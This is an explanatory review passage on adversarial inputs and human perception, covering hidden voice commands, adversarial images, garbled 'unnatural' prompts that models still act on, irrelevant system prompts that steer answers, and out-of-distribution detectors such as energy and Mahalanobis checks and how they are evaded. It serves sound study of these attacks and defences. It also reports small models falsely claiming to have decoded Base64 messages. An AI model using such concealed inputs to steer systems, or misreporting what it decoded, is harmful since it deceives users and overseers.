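Listeners might still need to catch only one word, since "crying" suggests "milk". The fifth experiment used garbled arithmetic problems such as "six minus two", with a choice of two answers. Listeners were right 64.6% of the time. Someone who heard only "minus" could have gained an advantage by always choosing the smaller number, so the researchers separately analyzed the trials where that strategy would fail. Listeners were right on 67.8% of those.

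Lepori and Firestone conclude that people can understand most or all of a garbled command under the right conditions. Listeners probably understood that much in only a minority of attempts. If they either worked out a sum fully or guessed, a score of 64.6% would mean they worked out about 29% of the sums and guessed the rest. They also knew that every clip contained two digits and either "plus" or "minus", which left only 110 possible problems. But phone commands also come from a fairly narrow range, and a person who catches only "9-1-1" may know enough to intervene.

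Listeners can rarely recover a command from these sounds when they have no idea what it might be, but the sounds nearly always give them some information about it. The forced-choice results refute the claim that people hear only noise, but they are consistent with the claim that a person in the room would usually not know what command the phone had just accepted.

### What such weak sensitivity is worth

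The first two scores look further apart than they are, because comparing two clips is easier than judging one. Sensitivity, or d′, puts them on the same scale. When a listener picks one of two clips and has no preference for left or right,

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct) = 1.41 × z(0.706) ≈ 0.77

The √2 corrects for the advantage of having two clips to compare. For single clips, the hit rate is the 63.0% of forward clips that listeners called speech. The false-alarm rate is the share of backward clips that they wrongly called speech, which is 100% − 61.5% = 38.5%. So

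d′ = z(0.630) − z(0.385) ≈ 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62

A listener with a d′ of 0.77 would get about 65% of single clips right, so most of the drop from 70.6% to 62.2% comes from the change of task. In the repeat of the first experiment, listeners got 63.8% right, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.50. These are estimates from group averages, but all are well below the d′ of 2 that Anna and Ben had in the earlier example.

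If someone hears 1,000 odd noises, 10 of which are hidden commands, and responds as the listeners in the second experiment did, they will flag about 6 of the commands and about 381 of the harmless noises. Only about one flag in 60 will be real, and few people would keep checking their phones with that many false alarms. A person with the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, who flags only 5% of harmless noises, will catch about 15% of the commands, and one who flags only 1% will catch about 4%.

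Someone who isn't expecting a command will probably have a stricter criterion for deciding that a sound is speech. Lepori and Firestone told their listeners that about half of the clips contained hidden English, and the listeners called 63% of the garbled phrases speech. Carlini and colleagues didn't tell their listeners to expect hidden speech, and only 24% of them tried to transcribe a garbled phrase. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since transcribing a phrase takes more than labelling it as speech, but a stricter criterion would also lower the percentage.

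The calculation may be too pessimistic in one respect, because garbled speech is unusually hard to tell apart from a command played backwards. It may be easier to tell apart from a kettle or a passing lorry, though nobody seems to have tested that. The calculation is too optimistic in other respects, because the volunteers were paying attention and could replay the clips, while a person at home hears the sound once, probably while doing something else. Such a weak ability to tell the sounds apart is most useful to someone who already has a reason for suspicion, such as a phone that lights up just after a strange noise.

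### Guessing a classifier's label

The same question arises for the evolved patterns and static that fool image classifiers. The people who created these images judged them unrecognisable without testing anyone. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told online volunteers about a machine that names pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the name it had given each picture. The researchers ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, using images that had not been designed with human vision in mind.

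In the first experiment, volunteers saw 48 evolved patterns, each with the classifier's label and another label picked at random from the set. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time. The second experiment replaced the random label with the classifier's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labelled "bagel". Two further experiments offered all 48 labels at once. In one of these, the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine, which made almost no difference.

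Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the classifier more often than chance, which was above 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often people agreed with it on average. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Images | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
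| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, with the classifier's second choice | 2 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, guessing the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
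| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surface textures | 2 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the classifier once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the classifier above chance, along with half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the classifier. The method is reasonable for showing that agreement isn't just luck, but it is a poor measure of how much agreement there is. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the classifier on even half of the images.

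Dujmović and colleagues also found that a few images accounted for much of the agreement. One evolved pattern labelled "chainlink fence", for example, looks like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. The researchers suspected people were mostly using broad features, such as colour or curvature, to rule out the less plausible options.

Their own experiments support this. They took ten of the evolved patterns and asked people to choose among four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When all four labels suited the picture, the figure fell to 28.5%. For example, a glowing orange curve that the classifier had labelled "volcano" appeared with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The classifier was more than 99% confident in its label,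 even though its options included all of these alternatives and hundreds more.

Agreement between people and the classifier depended as much on the choice of image as on the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several patterns for each category, and the classifier was equally confident about all of them. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which pattern looked most and least like the named object, then tested other people on both sets. Agreement was well above chance for the patterns judged most similar and below chance for those judged least similar. People found patterns no easier when nearly all of ten different networks gave them the same label. When the label choices included suitable alternatives, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

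Studies conflict on whether people can match static images to the labels classifiers give them. Zhou and Firestone showed people eight static images and asked which one matched a label such as "robin", and people beat chance on all eight. They point out that close inspection sometimes reveals a small object near the middle. Dujmović and colleagues ran a similar test with new static images, shown three at a time. Agreement was at chance, and no image scored significantly above it. Agreement was also at chance for static evolved to fool a digit-reading network. People can therefore find a faint resemblance to the label in some static images but apparently not in others, although a classifier labels both kinds with confidence.

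Zhou and Firestone's volunteers improved over the eight static trials, which the researchers take as a sign that training might help reviewers. But all eight images stayed on the screen, so people could have improved by ruling out the ones they had already matched rather than by learning.

The two groups' data are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. People do pick up some of the features that lead a classifier to its label, but for most images these features only narrow the options to a group of similar-looking things, whereas the classifier uses them to pick one category out of a thousand. This is mostly good news for anyone relying on human review, because people can see what the classifier responded to without accepting the image themselves. Zhou and Firestone note that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a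 dog. Similarly, a reviewer can see the red stitching in the "baseball" pattern and still know that it isn't a photograph of a baseball.

### Small changes to ordinary photographs

Perturbed inputs are harder for a reviewer to judge because they still look like ordinary photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see any trace of the wrong label in the subtlest ones, such as a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. Two sets of experiments have tested whether such changes affect people at all.

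In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations to the photographs were noticeable but did not change what people saw when they had unlimited time.

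Any added noise could make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the researchers compared each altered photograph with one that had the same alteration turned upside down. The flipped alteration adds the same amount of noise but hardly ever misleads a network. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the original alteration than with the flipped one. In another test, neither available label was correct. For example, people might have to answer "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make networks label it "dog". They chose the network's label more often than chance, which a general loss of image quality wouldn't explain.

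The effect was small. Dujmović and colleagues note that people's accuracy fell by less than 10% compared with unaltered photographs. In the test without a correct label, the bias was significant only when people answered quickly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's slower processing, in which later stages feed information back to earlier ones, may protect people who have time to look. They say it is also possible that people remain vulnerable with unlimited time, but in ways that images made from these networks don't exploit.

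Several of the same researchers, now at Google and Google DeepMind, later dropped the time limit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) begins with a brief-exposure experiment with the same design and number of participants as the earlier one. It is probably the same data, so it shouldn't count as a replication. In an added check, people had unlimited time to label cats and dogs, and they still mislabeled 13.5% of the altered photographs and 8.9% of the flipped controls. This suggests that part of the original effect came from alterations covering up details that people needed.

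The new experiments used much smaller changes, between 2 and 16 steps on a pixel's 256-step brightness scale. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. They looked at two copies of a photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then said which looked more like a certain thing. In the most convincing version of the experiment, one copy of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the more cat-like omelette in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their choices shifted with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted. If people had simply preferred the sharper or less distorted copy, they would have chosen the same one for both questions.

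With the smallest changes, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This is a more extreme case of what Lepori and Firestone found with speech, because the participants had information that they weren't aware of and so couldn't have described.

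For practical purposes, perturbed photographs still look ordinary to people. A rate of 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07. The researchers had hundreds of participants, so they could be confident that the result wasn't luck, but one person would have to judge about 2,500 pairs before a 52% score stood two standard errors above chance. Both copies in each pair were also altered, and the question named the category to look for, so the experiment didn't test whether people can detect an alteration. A reviewer sees only one photograph and doesn't know which wrong label to consider.

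Veerabadran and colleagues warn that someone could use such images to influence people on a large scale, for example by making a politician look slightly more trustworthy. This remains speculation, because their experiments measured only forced choices about objects and animals. How much people perceive also depends partly on the model that an input was made for. People consistently found alterations made from vision transformers more like the target category than those made from convolutional networks, possibly because the transformer alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

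### Commands inside ordinary-sounding audio

A garbled command sounds strange, but other attacks hide a command in a recording that people hear as normal speech, music or birdsong. Even a listener who understands every word of these perturbed inputs will not know what the recogniser has transcribed.

In 2018, researchers tested altered speech on people as well as with acoustic measures. Their recordings included newspaper sentences altered so that a speech recogniser transcribed something unrelated. For example, it transcribed a sentence about a Disney project as one about a space invader. Twenty-two people listened through headphones in a soundproofed room, replayed the clips as often as they wished and wrote down the words. Their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text, was 12.59% for the original recordings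 and 12.61% for the altered ones. The alterations therefore didn't make the speech noticeably harder to understand. Nobody heard the sentences that the recogniser transcribed. The listeners' answers shared only short words with those sentences, such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original recordings.

The alterations weren't completely inaudible. In a second test, people rated the quality of altered clips next to the originals, and the 27 whose ratings counted usually preferred the originals. The changes also exceeded the estimated limits of hearing by a few decibels on average. But neither result shows whether a person who hears only the altered clip would notice a problem. A slight hiss is common in recordings, and a listener at home has no original for comparison.

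These listeners also took the kind of test that underestimated how well people perceived the garbled commands. They wrote down what they heard, but weren't asked to choose which of two sentences a clip concealed or which of two clips contained a command. Nobody recognised any speech when the researchers played only the difference between an original and its altered version, so the test is unlikely to have missed a strong ability to hear the commands, though it could have missed a weak one. Lepori and Firestone mention a similar attack whose developers said that people could hear the alterations if they listened closely.

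Someone listening for attacks can easily notice a garbled command but will have very little idea of what it means. They have almost no reason to suspect a concealed command, because they hear a clear message. Researchers have since extended concealed attacks to audio-language models, which take speech directly as input, so a person can hear an ordinary recording while the model acts on something else.

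## Why do language models act on text that reads as gibberish?

Language models act on text that reads as gibberish mainly because it still contains recognisable pieces, and models rely less than people do on word order, spelling and punctuation. Researchers often call such text unreadable to people but have rarely asked people to read it. In some well-known examples, a patient reader can find most of the original words, so the gap between people and models is probably smaller here than for images of static that a classifier labels as a lion.

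### How a model reads text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates those numbers using the tokens around it, usually the earlier ones. It then calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

A small typo can greatly change a word's tokens. A tokenizer might have a single token for "starfish" but split "starfihs" into several unrelated pieces. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that read text as images, notes that typos can change how models represent familiar words. The same text can also be split into tokens in different ways, so *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tests new splits separately from typos, which change the visible text.

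Models can often make sense of garbled text. A model can relate two tokens however much clutter separates them, while a person reading in order tends to lose track of the meaning. Its training text usually includes computer code, broken web pages, misspelt posts and sentences that switch language, and predicting the next token in such material requires picking out the parts that matter. A model also makes a prediction for any sequence of tokens, grammatical or not. Unlike an image classifier, a chat model can reply that the input makes no sense, but it does so only if that reply is more probable than an attempt at an answer.

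Even ordinary text contains more tokens than a model needs to produce the same output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) had Pythia-6.9B, a small open model, continue passages from Wikipedia. They then deleted tokens from each passage as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. On average they could remove 61% of the tokens, often leaving text that read like a telegram. But shuffling the remaining tokens produced continuations that had almost nothing in common with the earlier ones.

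Stronger models have handled even more disordered text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in a reading test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 87.4%, while the older GPT-3.5's fell from 92.5% to 45.6%. When random letters replaced the real ones, GPT-4 scored only 46.5%, so it must have been decoding the scrambled words rather than just guessing from the questions.

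### Sentences rewritten for models

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for versions of ordinary sentences that look like noise but keep their meaning for a model. For a sentence S, the "unnatural" version is the string x that maximises

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

Here M ranges over the models used in the search, t ranges over instructions such as "translate this into natural language", and P_M is the probability that model M responds with S. The formula therefore counts x as a good version if the models can turn it back into the original, regardless of how x looks to a person.

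The search starts with the words of S in random order, with some exclamation marks inserted. It then changes one token at a time, keeping the changes that raise the score most. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, guide the search. The starting string is also the control. It already contains all the words of S, so if models did as well on it as on the final string, the search would have added nothing.

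One test used 100 short facts about invented companies and people, which models couldn't have learned in training. The other used 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Duan and colleagues garbled the background information but asked the questions in plain English. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| Test and models | Natural | Shuffled, with symbols | Unnatural |
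| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts, two search models | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts, five other models | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Simple arithmetic, two search models | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Simple arithmetic, five other models | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The search did not use the five other models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Their scores show that the strings, unlike most late-stage metamers, don't depend on the peculiarities of one model.

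The test of invented facts is easier than it looks, because the questions repeat much of the original sentence that was garbled. One fact was that a company called EcoGardens had launched a sustainable packaging initiative, and one question asked which company had launched it. The garbled version still contains the name, with three letters added to the end. The arithmetic problems are a better test, because a model has to combine several numbers and can't copy the answer.

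Duan and colleagues also trained three models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with good answers in normal English. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won 49.7% of the time on average against the same models trained on readable instructions. On a broad set of question-answering tests, they scored 0.547, 0.605 and 0.748, compared with 0.557, 0.605 and 0.760 for readable instructions. Training with no instructions gave 0.516, 0.582 and 0.631. Only Llama-3-70B did much worse without instructions, so the two smaller models apparently learned most of what they needed from the readable answers.

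To see how models use the strings, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's final activations changed. Deleting a word from the original sentence usually changed them more than deleting noise. The activations for the garbled and natural versions also became more alike as the model read the question. The researchers conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the sentence's meaning from the remaining words, with help from the question.

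Filtering probably explains part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. The shuffled control had all the right words and less clutter, yet models did much worse on it. The search must have improved something else, perhaps by putting related words together or adding hints. For example, the garbled EcoGardens sentence contains "nouvelles", which is French for "new", and "packstoff", which is close to the German for packaging material.

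Duan and colleagues also compared their unnatural strings with shortened sentences that kept only the most influential 30% to 70% of the original tokens. Models scored at most 0.28 on the shortened sentences, even with random tokens added, and between 0.41 and 0.75 on the unnatural strings. The researchers take this as evidence that their strings preserve more than keywords. But the shortened sentences could leave out numbers that the problem needs. In the paper's example, all of them lack the 14 in a problem about a seastar with 14 arms, so no reader could reliably solve the problem from them.

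### Could a person read them?

That example starts from the sentence "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The unnatural version contains "algebra dinner! absolutely 7", fragments of code and a German-looking word. It also contains all four quantities (7, one, 5 and 14) and the words "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms".

The string doesn't show which number belongs to which animal, since 5 and 14 appear side by side just before "starfish". Someone asked for the total number of arms could still work it out, because starfish usually have five arms, and 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. A person skimming a page of such text would probably give up, but that doesn't mean they couldn't read it. Another of the paper's examples, a sentence about a share price that increased by 20%, is harder. It keeps "stock", "price" and "20%" but has no plain English word for "increased",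 so an English reader might have to guess whether the price rose or fell.

Duan and colleagues describe the strings as incomprehensible to people, but this is only their impression, because they tested no human readers. They acknowledge that the strings inevitably contain some of the original words, and report that results were much worse when they excluded those words from the search. Much of the strings' effect on the model therefore seems to come from the parts that a person can read.

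A fair test would give people the natural, shuffled and unnatural versions with the same questions, score their answers by the same rules and pay them for correct answers. It should also include a forced choice, perhaps between the original sentence and one with a number changed, because people often recognise more than they can write down. Some readers should have plenty of time and others only a few seconds. Another group should see the strings without any question, as a reviewer scanning a log would. The claim that people can't read the unnatural versions would hold if they matched the models on natural sentences but did far worse on unnatural ones. The same design would suit reasoning text that people find hard to follow.

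An earlier paper, *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023), made a similar claim about whole prompts. It found strings, which it calls unintelligible to humans, that make models respond much as they do to an ordinary prompt. For example, several models are more likely to explain how stars form when given "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than when given a normal question about it. But a person can see "stars" and the remains of "production" and "effect" in that string, and might well guess the topic.

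The study closest to a human test is by Rakotonirina and colleagues, who examined similar ten-token prompts. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens in these prompts never occur in the model's training text, so the prompts would have high perplexity, meaning that a model assigns them a low probability. The researchers found that they could delete about a fifth of the tokens without effect. Of the rest, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords with only a few substitutes, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was usually essential and led naturally into the model's response.

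The four authors then marked which tokens looked important. The tokens they marked had a median of 2 substitutes that left the response unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. Their judgements therefore partly matched how the model used the prompt. But they were experts and could see the response as they judged, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary reader could predict what a model will do with such a prompt.

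All these strings look strange, but text can also carry content that people don't see, such as invisible characters. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) notes that these characters can be included when people copy text from websites.

### Irrelevant and garbled instructions

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a user's question to tell the model how to behave. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for system prompts that seemed unrelated to the task but still changed the results. One model wrote candidates, a filter rejected any that used words connected with the task, and the best ones served as examples for the next round.

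They tested four models on seven sets of questions, covering mathematics, medicine, science, murder mysteries and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The standard prompts give general advice, such as to reason step by step. The optimiser is a program that tailors a relevant prompt to each set.

| Model | Best standard prompt | Optimised relevant prompt | Irrelevant prompt |
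| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The irrelevant prompts clearly outperformed the standard ones on the two larger models, but not on the two smaller ones. They were also less irrelevant than the name suggests. One was an instruction to slide tiles until one fitted the slot, then give its letter without mentioning the others. A person would find this odd but could work out that it means "choose one answer and be brief".

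Some of the gain may come from the form of the answers. Under the best standard prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 83% of the GSM8K problems, which seems low for such a model. Its answers may have run too long or been in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Form clearly mattered in another comparison, where OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of the problems with a prompt found for GSM8K, but 14.2% with a prompt found for medical multiple-choice questions. The medical prompt may have led the model to answer with a letter.

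The researchers also searched for prompts that would make models always choose option A. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, one such prompt made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. Again the meaning wasn't well hidden, since one example described a cave in which only the first breath leaves a cloud. Prompts meant to make this model produce prime numbers worked only 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a direct order.

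Batorski and colleagues also tested GPQA prompts whose tokens were mostly meaningless strings such as "b9#yk-w3". Qwen3.5-27B got 55.2% of the questions right with these prompts, compared with 54.4% with the readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. Judging from the scores, the test had about 90 questions, so the model got about 13 more right than with the standard prompt. OLMo-3-7B gained about one percentage point over its best standard prompt, well within the variation between runs, and the two smallest models did worse.

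The gibberish prompts contained some readable English. The published example for raising accuracy includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and an instruction to finish with only the letter of the chosen option. Batorski and colleagues attribute the effect to such constraints on the form of the answer. Their published comparison doesn't test the English fragments alone, so it can't show whether the noise contributed anything. When they wanted the model to always choose A, garbled prompts achieved this only 56.7% of the time. The model evidently followed simple English despite a great deal of noise, but there is little sign that the noise itself conveyed anything to it.

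### Do stronger models question garbled text?

Stronger models often decode garbled text better. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, Llama-3-70B solved 75% of the unnatural arithmetic problems and the smaller Llama-3-8B solved 50%, but GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 both solved 53%.

Results on ordinary typing errors are also mixed. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), hitting a neighbouring key by mistake lowered models' scores by about 1 to 5 percentage points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found larger losses from the keyboard errors it tested. GPT-4o lost 8.0 points on average, while the newer GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 without extended reasoning and 14.7 with it. The study suggests that a long chain of reasoning can carry an early misreading forward instead of correcting it.

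There is less evidence on whether stronger models are more likely to say that something is wrong. No study seems to have compared how often weaker and stronger models question garbled text that carries a message. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text without one, using short jumbles of characters from several writing systems. The sensible response is a brief request for clarification, and the study estimated how often a model instead wrote at least 20,000 tokens.

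Phi-4-reasoning ran on for all 200 strings in its test. The estimated rates were about 7% for Qwen3.8-27B, 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial strings sent to Claude. Qwen3-14B, which is smaller and older than GPT-5.4, ran on only about 0.4% of the time, so the rate doesn't simply fall as models get stronger.

In many of the runaway responses, the model correctly identified the problem. Qwen3.5-9B wrote that the text was unreadable, drafted a polite request to send it again and called the draft final, then kept redrafting the request until the response reached the length limit. Eshra and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common the pattern is, only that a model can describe an input as gibberish and still fail to act on that judgement.

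Small models can also fail without any sign of doubt. When Maddula gave some of them requests in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, their replies often included a claim to have decoded the message but answered a different one. One reply was a recipe for tomato sauce, which would look normal to a person who saw only the reply.

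## Does anything inside a model register that an input is wrong?

Something inside a model often does register that an input is wrong, but no automatic check reliably reproduces a person's judgement that an input is odd. The usual checks measure narrower things, such as how far one label outscores the others, how unusual the activations are, or how improbable a piece of text is. They can flag inputs that people find ordinary and miss inputs that people find meaningless. Even when the activations clearly separate an abnormal input from normal ones, the model may answer as though the input were normal.

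### Confidence and energy

The simplest check flags any input for which a classifier's confidence in its top label falls below a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. They then count how many out-of-distribution inputs the check flags.

Confidence is the same for scores of 12, 7 and 7 as for scores of −10, −15 and −15, because only the gaps count. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a measure that also uses the level of the scores. For scores f_1 to f_K,

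energy = −log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

Ordinary images tend to have a high score for some label, and therefore low energy. The first set of scores has an energy of about −12.0 and the second about 10.0, so a check based on energy can distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues report that a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten categories. The energies for the two images were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, the confidence check missed 51% of the images on average, and the energy check missed 33%.

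Energy is an improvement, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check measures the right thing. Both depend on how strongly the scores support one of the model's existing labels, which is different from whether the input belongs to any of those categories. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

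Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, confidence, energy and two similar scores missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. The scores also flagged some ordinary photographs from the same collection as the training images. When a photograph shows several objects, more than one label can be correct, so the network divides its confidence among them.

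### Distance from the training examples

Another approach looks at activations before the network turns them into scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average activations for each category, μ_c, from the training images. They also calculate Σ, a table of how much the activations vary around those averages and how they vary together. For an input with activations a, the squared Mahalanobis distance to category c is

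(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

The check uses the distance to the nearest category and flags the input if that distance is too large.

Unlike ordinary distance, this measure divides by the usual variation. Suppose one activation typically varies by 10 around its average and another by 1, and the two vary independently. An input that is 5 above average on both has a squared distance of (5/10)² + (5/1)² = 25.25. Almost all of this comes from the second activation, for which a difference of 5 is very unusual.

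Lee and colleagues tested the check on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, confidence caught 32% of them and distance caught 55%. Distance caught 96% when the researchers combined the distances from several layers and slightly adjusted each image before measuring it.

The check can only use differences that the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance check to detect images of dogs. Given one dog and one familiar image, the check would rank the dog as more unusual about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its activations for the two overlapped. Similarly, a late-stage metamer of a bear looks like noise to a person but produces nearly the same activations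 as a photograph of a bear.

Larger networks learn more distinctions, but this improves the detection of unfamiliar images only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to learn from. Even this classifier, using activations from a very large vision transformer, fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect ranking on a hard set of unfamiliar categories.

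Generative models have this problem too, even though they estimate how probable an image is. To decide whether an image comes from a different source, a detector has to compare that estimate with the image's probability under that source, which it usually doesn't know. When Li and colleagues made a statistical model of a network's activations fit the training data progressively worse, it became better at detecting unfamiliar images. Modeling normal inputs more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily make a detector better at finding abnormal ones.

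### Noise that keeps its correct label

Borji's noise pictures are a severe test of these checks. Each differs from the original photograph by more than a set minimum, ε, but the model still labels it correctly. Borji showed people CIFAR-10 pictures with different amounts of change and measured how often they named the object. As a control, people also saw photographs with an equal amount of random noise.

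| Minimum change, ε | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's accuracy | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| People's accuracy with random noise | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Model's accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flagged by confidence or energy | about 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by distance | about 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

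The human results come from a pilot with five people and 260 judgements. Only 12 judgements were of altered pictures at the largest change, so the accuracy of 0.08 is one correct answer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.25. Accuracy clearly fell a long way, but the pilot is too small to show exactly how far. People could answer "cannot tell", and did so 83% of the time at the largest change. They might have picked up something from these pictures that would have shown up if they had been forced to choose.

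The random noise tested whether people failed because of the particular pattern in Borji's pictures or because so much of the image had changed. The results for people were inconclusive. People did somewhat better on Borji's pictures than on the noise at some levels and worse at others, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

All the other recognition figures come from models used as substitutes for people. The second network got 48.5% of the most altered pictures right, but only 14.5% of photographs with equal random noise. CLIP, an image-and-text model, got 24% of the most altered pictures right. On larger photographs from ImageNet, however, CLIP recognised Borji's pictures less often than photographs with equal noise (33% against 61%). These results conflict, so they don't settle the question either. The models are also imperfect substitutes, since the second network recognised about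 half of the pictures that nearly everyone in the pilot had failed to recognise.

The confidence check failed because Borji made the pictures with a search that rewarded a high probability for the correct label. The search probably also raised the label's score, which would lower the energy and make the pictures rate as more ordinary on the energy check. Borji's measure of calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, also showed no problem, because the model was about 100% confident and 100% correct.

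The distance check did not reproduce human judgement. It flagged every picture, even at the smallest change, when people could still name 88% of them. It also flagged 98% of conventional perturbed inputs, which look ordinary to people, but only 70% of house numbers, which anyone would see don't belong among photographs of animals and vehicles. The comparison is indirect because Borji asked people what the pictures showed, not whether they looked odd. Even so, the check was evidently responding to something other than recognisability.

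Whether the pictures were flagged also depended on the check and the network. A related check, which compared the direction of a picture's activations with the directions for its nearest training examples, flagged none of the pictures. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis check flagged 1% of pictures at the smallest change and 50% at the largest. It failed almost completely when Borji optimised the pictures to evade it.

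Adversarial training raised a network's accuracy on images with small malicious changes from 0% to 45%, but the network still kept its label for all of the most heavily altered pictures. Across the networks Borji compared, resistance to small changes was essentially uncorrelated with resistance to these large ones.

### Perplexity for text

The usual check for odd text is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the tokens improbable. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the underlying idea with a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" and unlikely to be "refrigerator". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the standard definition, in which the logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p over all N tokens, where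 p is the probability that the model gave each token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)))

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a text. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is (1/0.01)^(1/3), or about 4.6. A text in which every token was a choice among 4.6 equally likely options would have the same perplexity. If the last token had a probability of 0.00001 instead, the perplexity would be 100.

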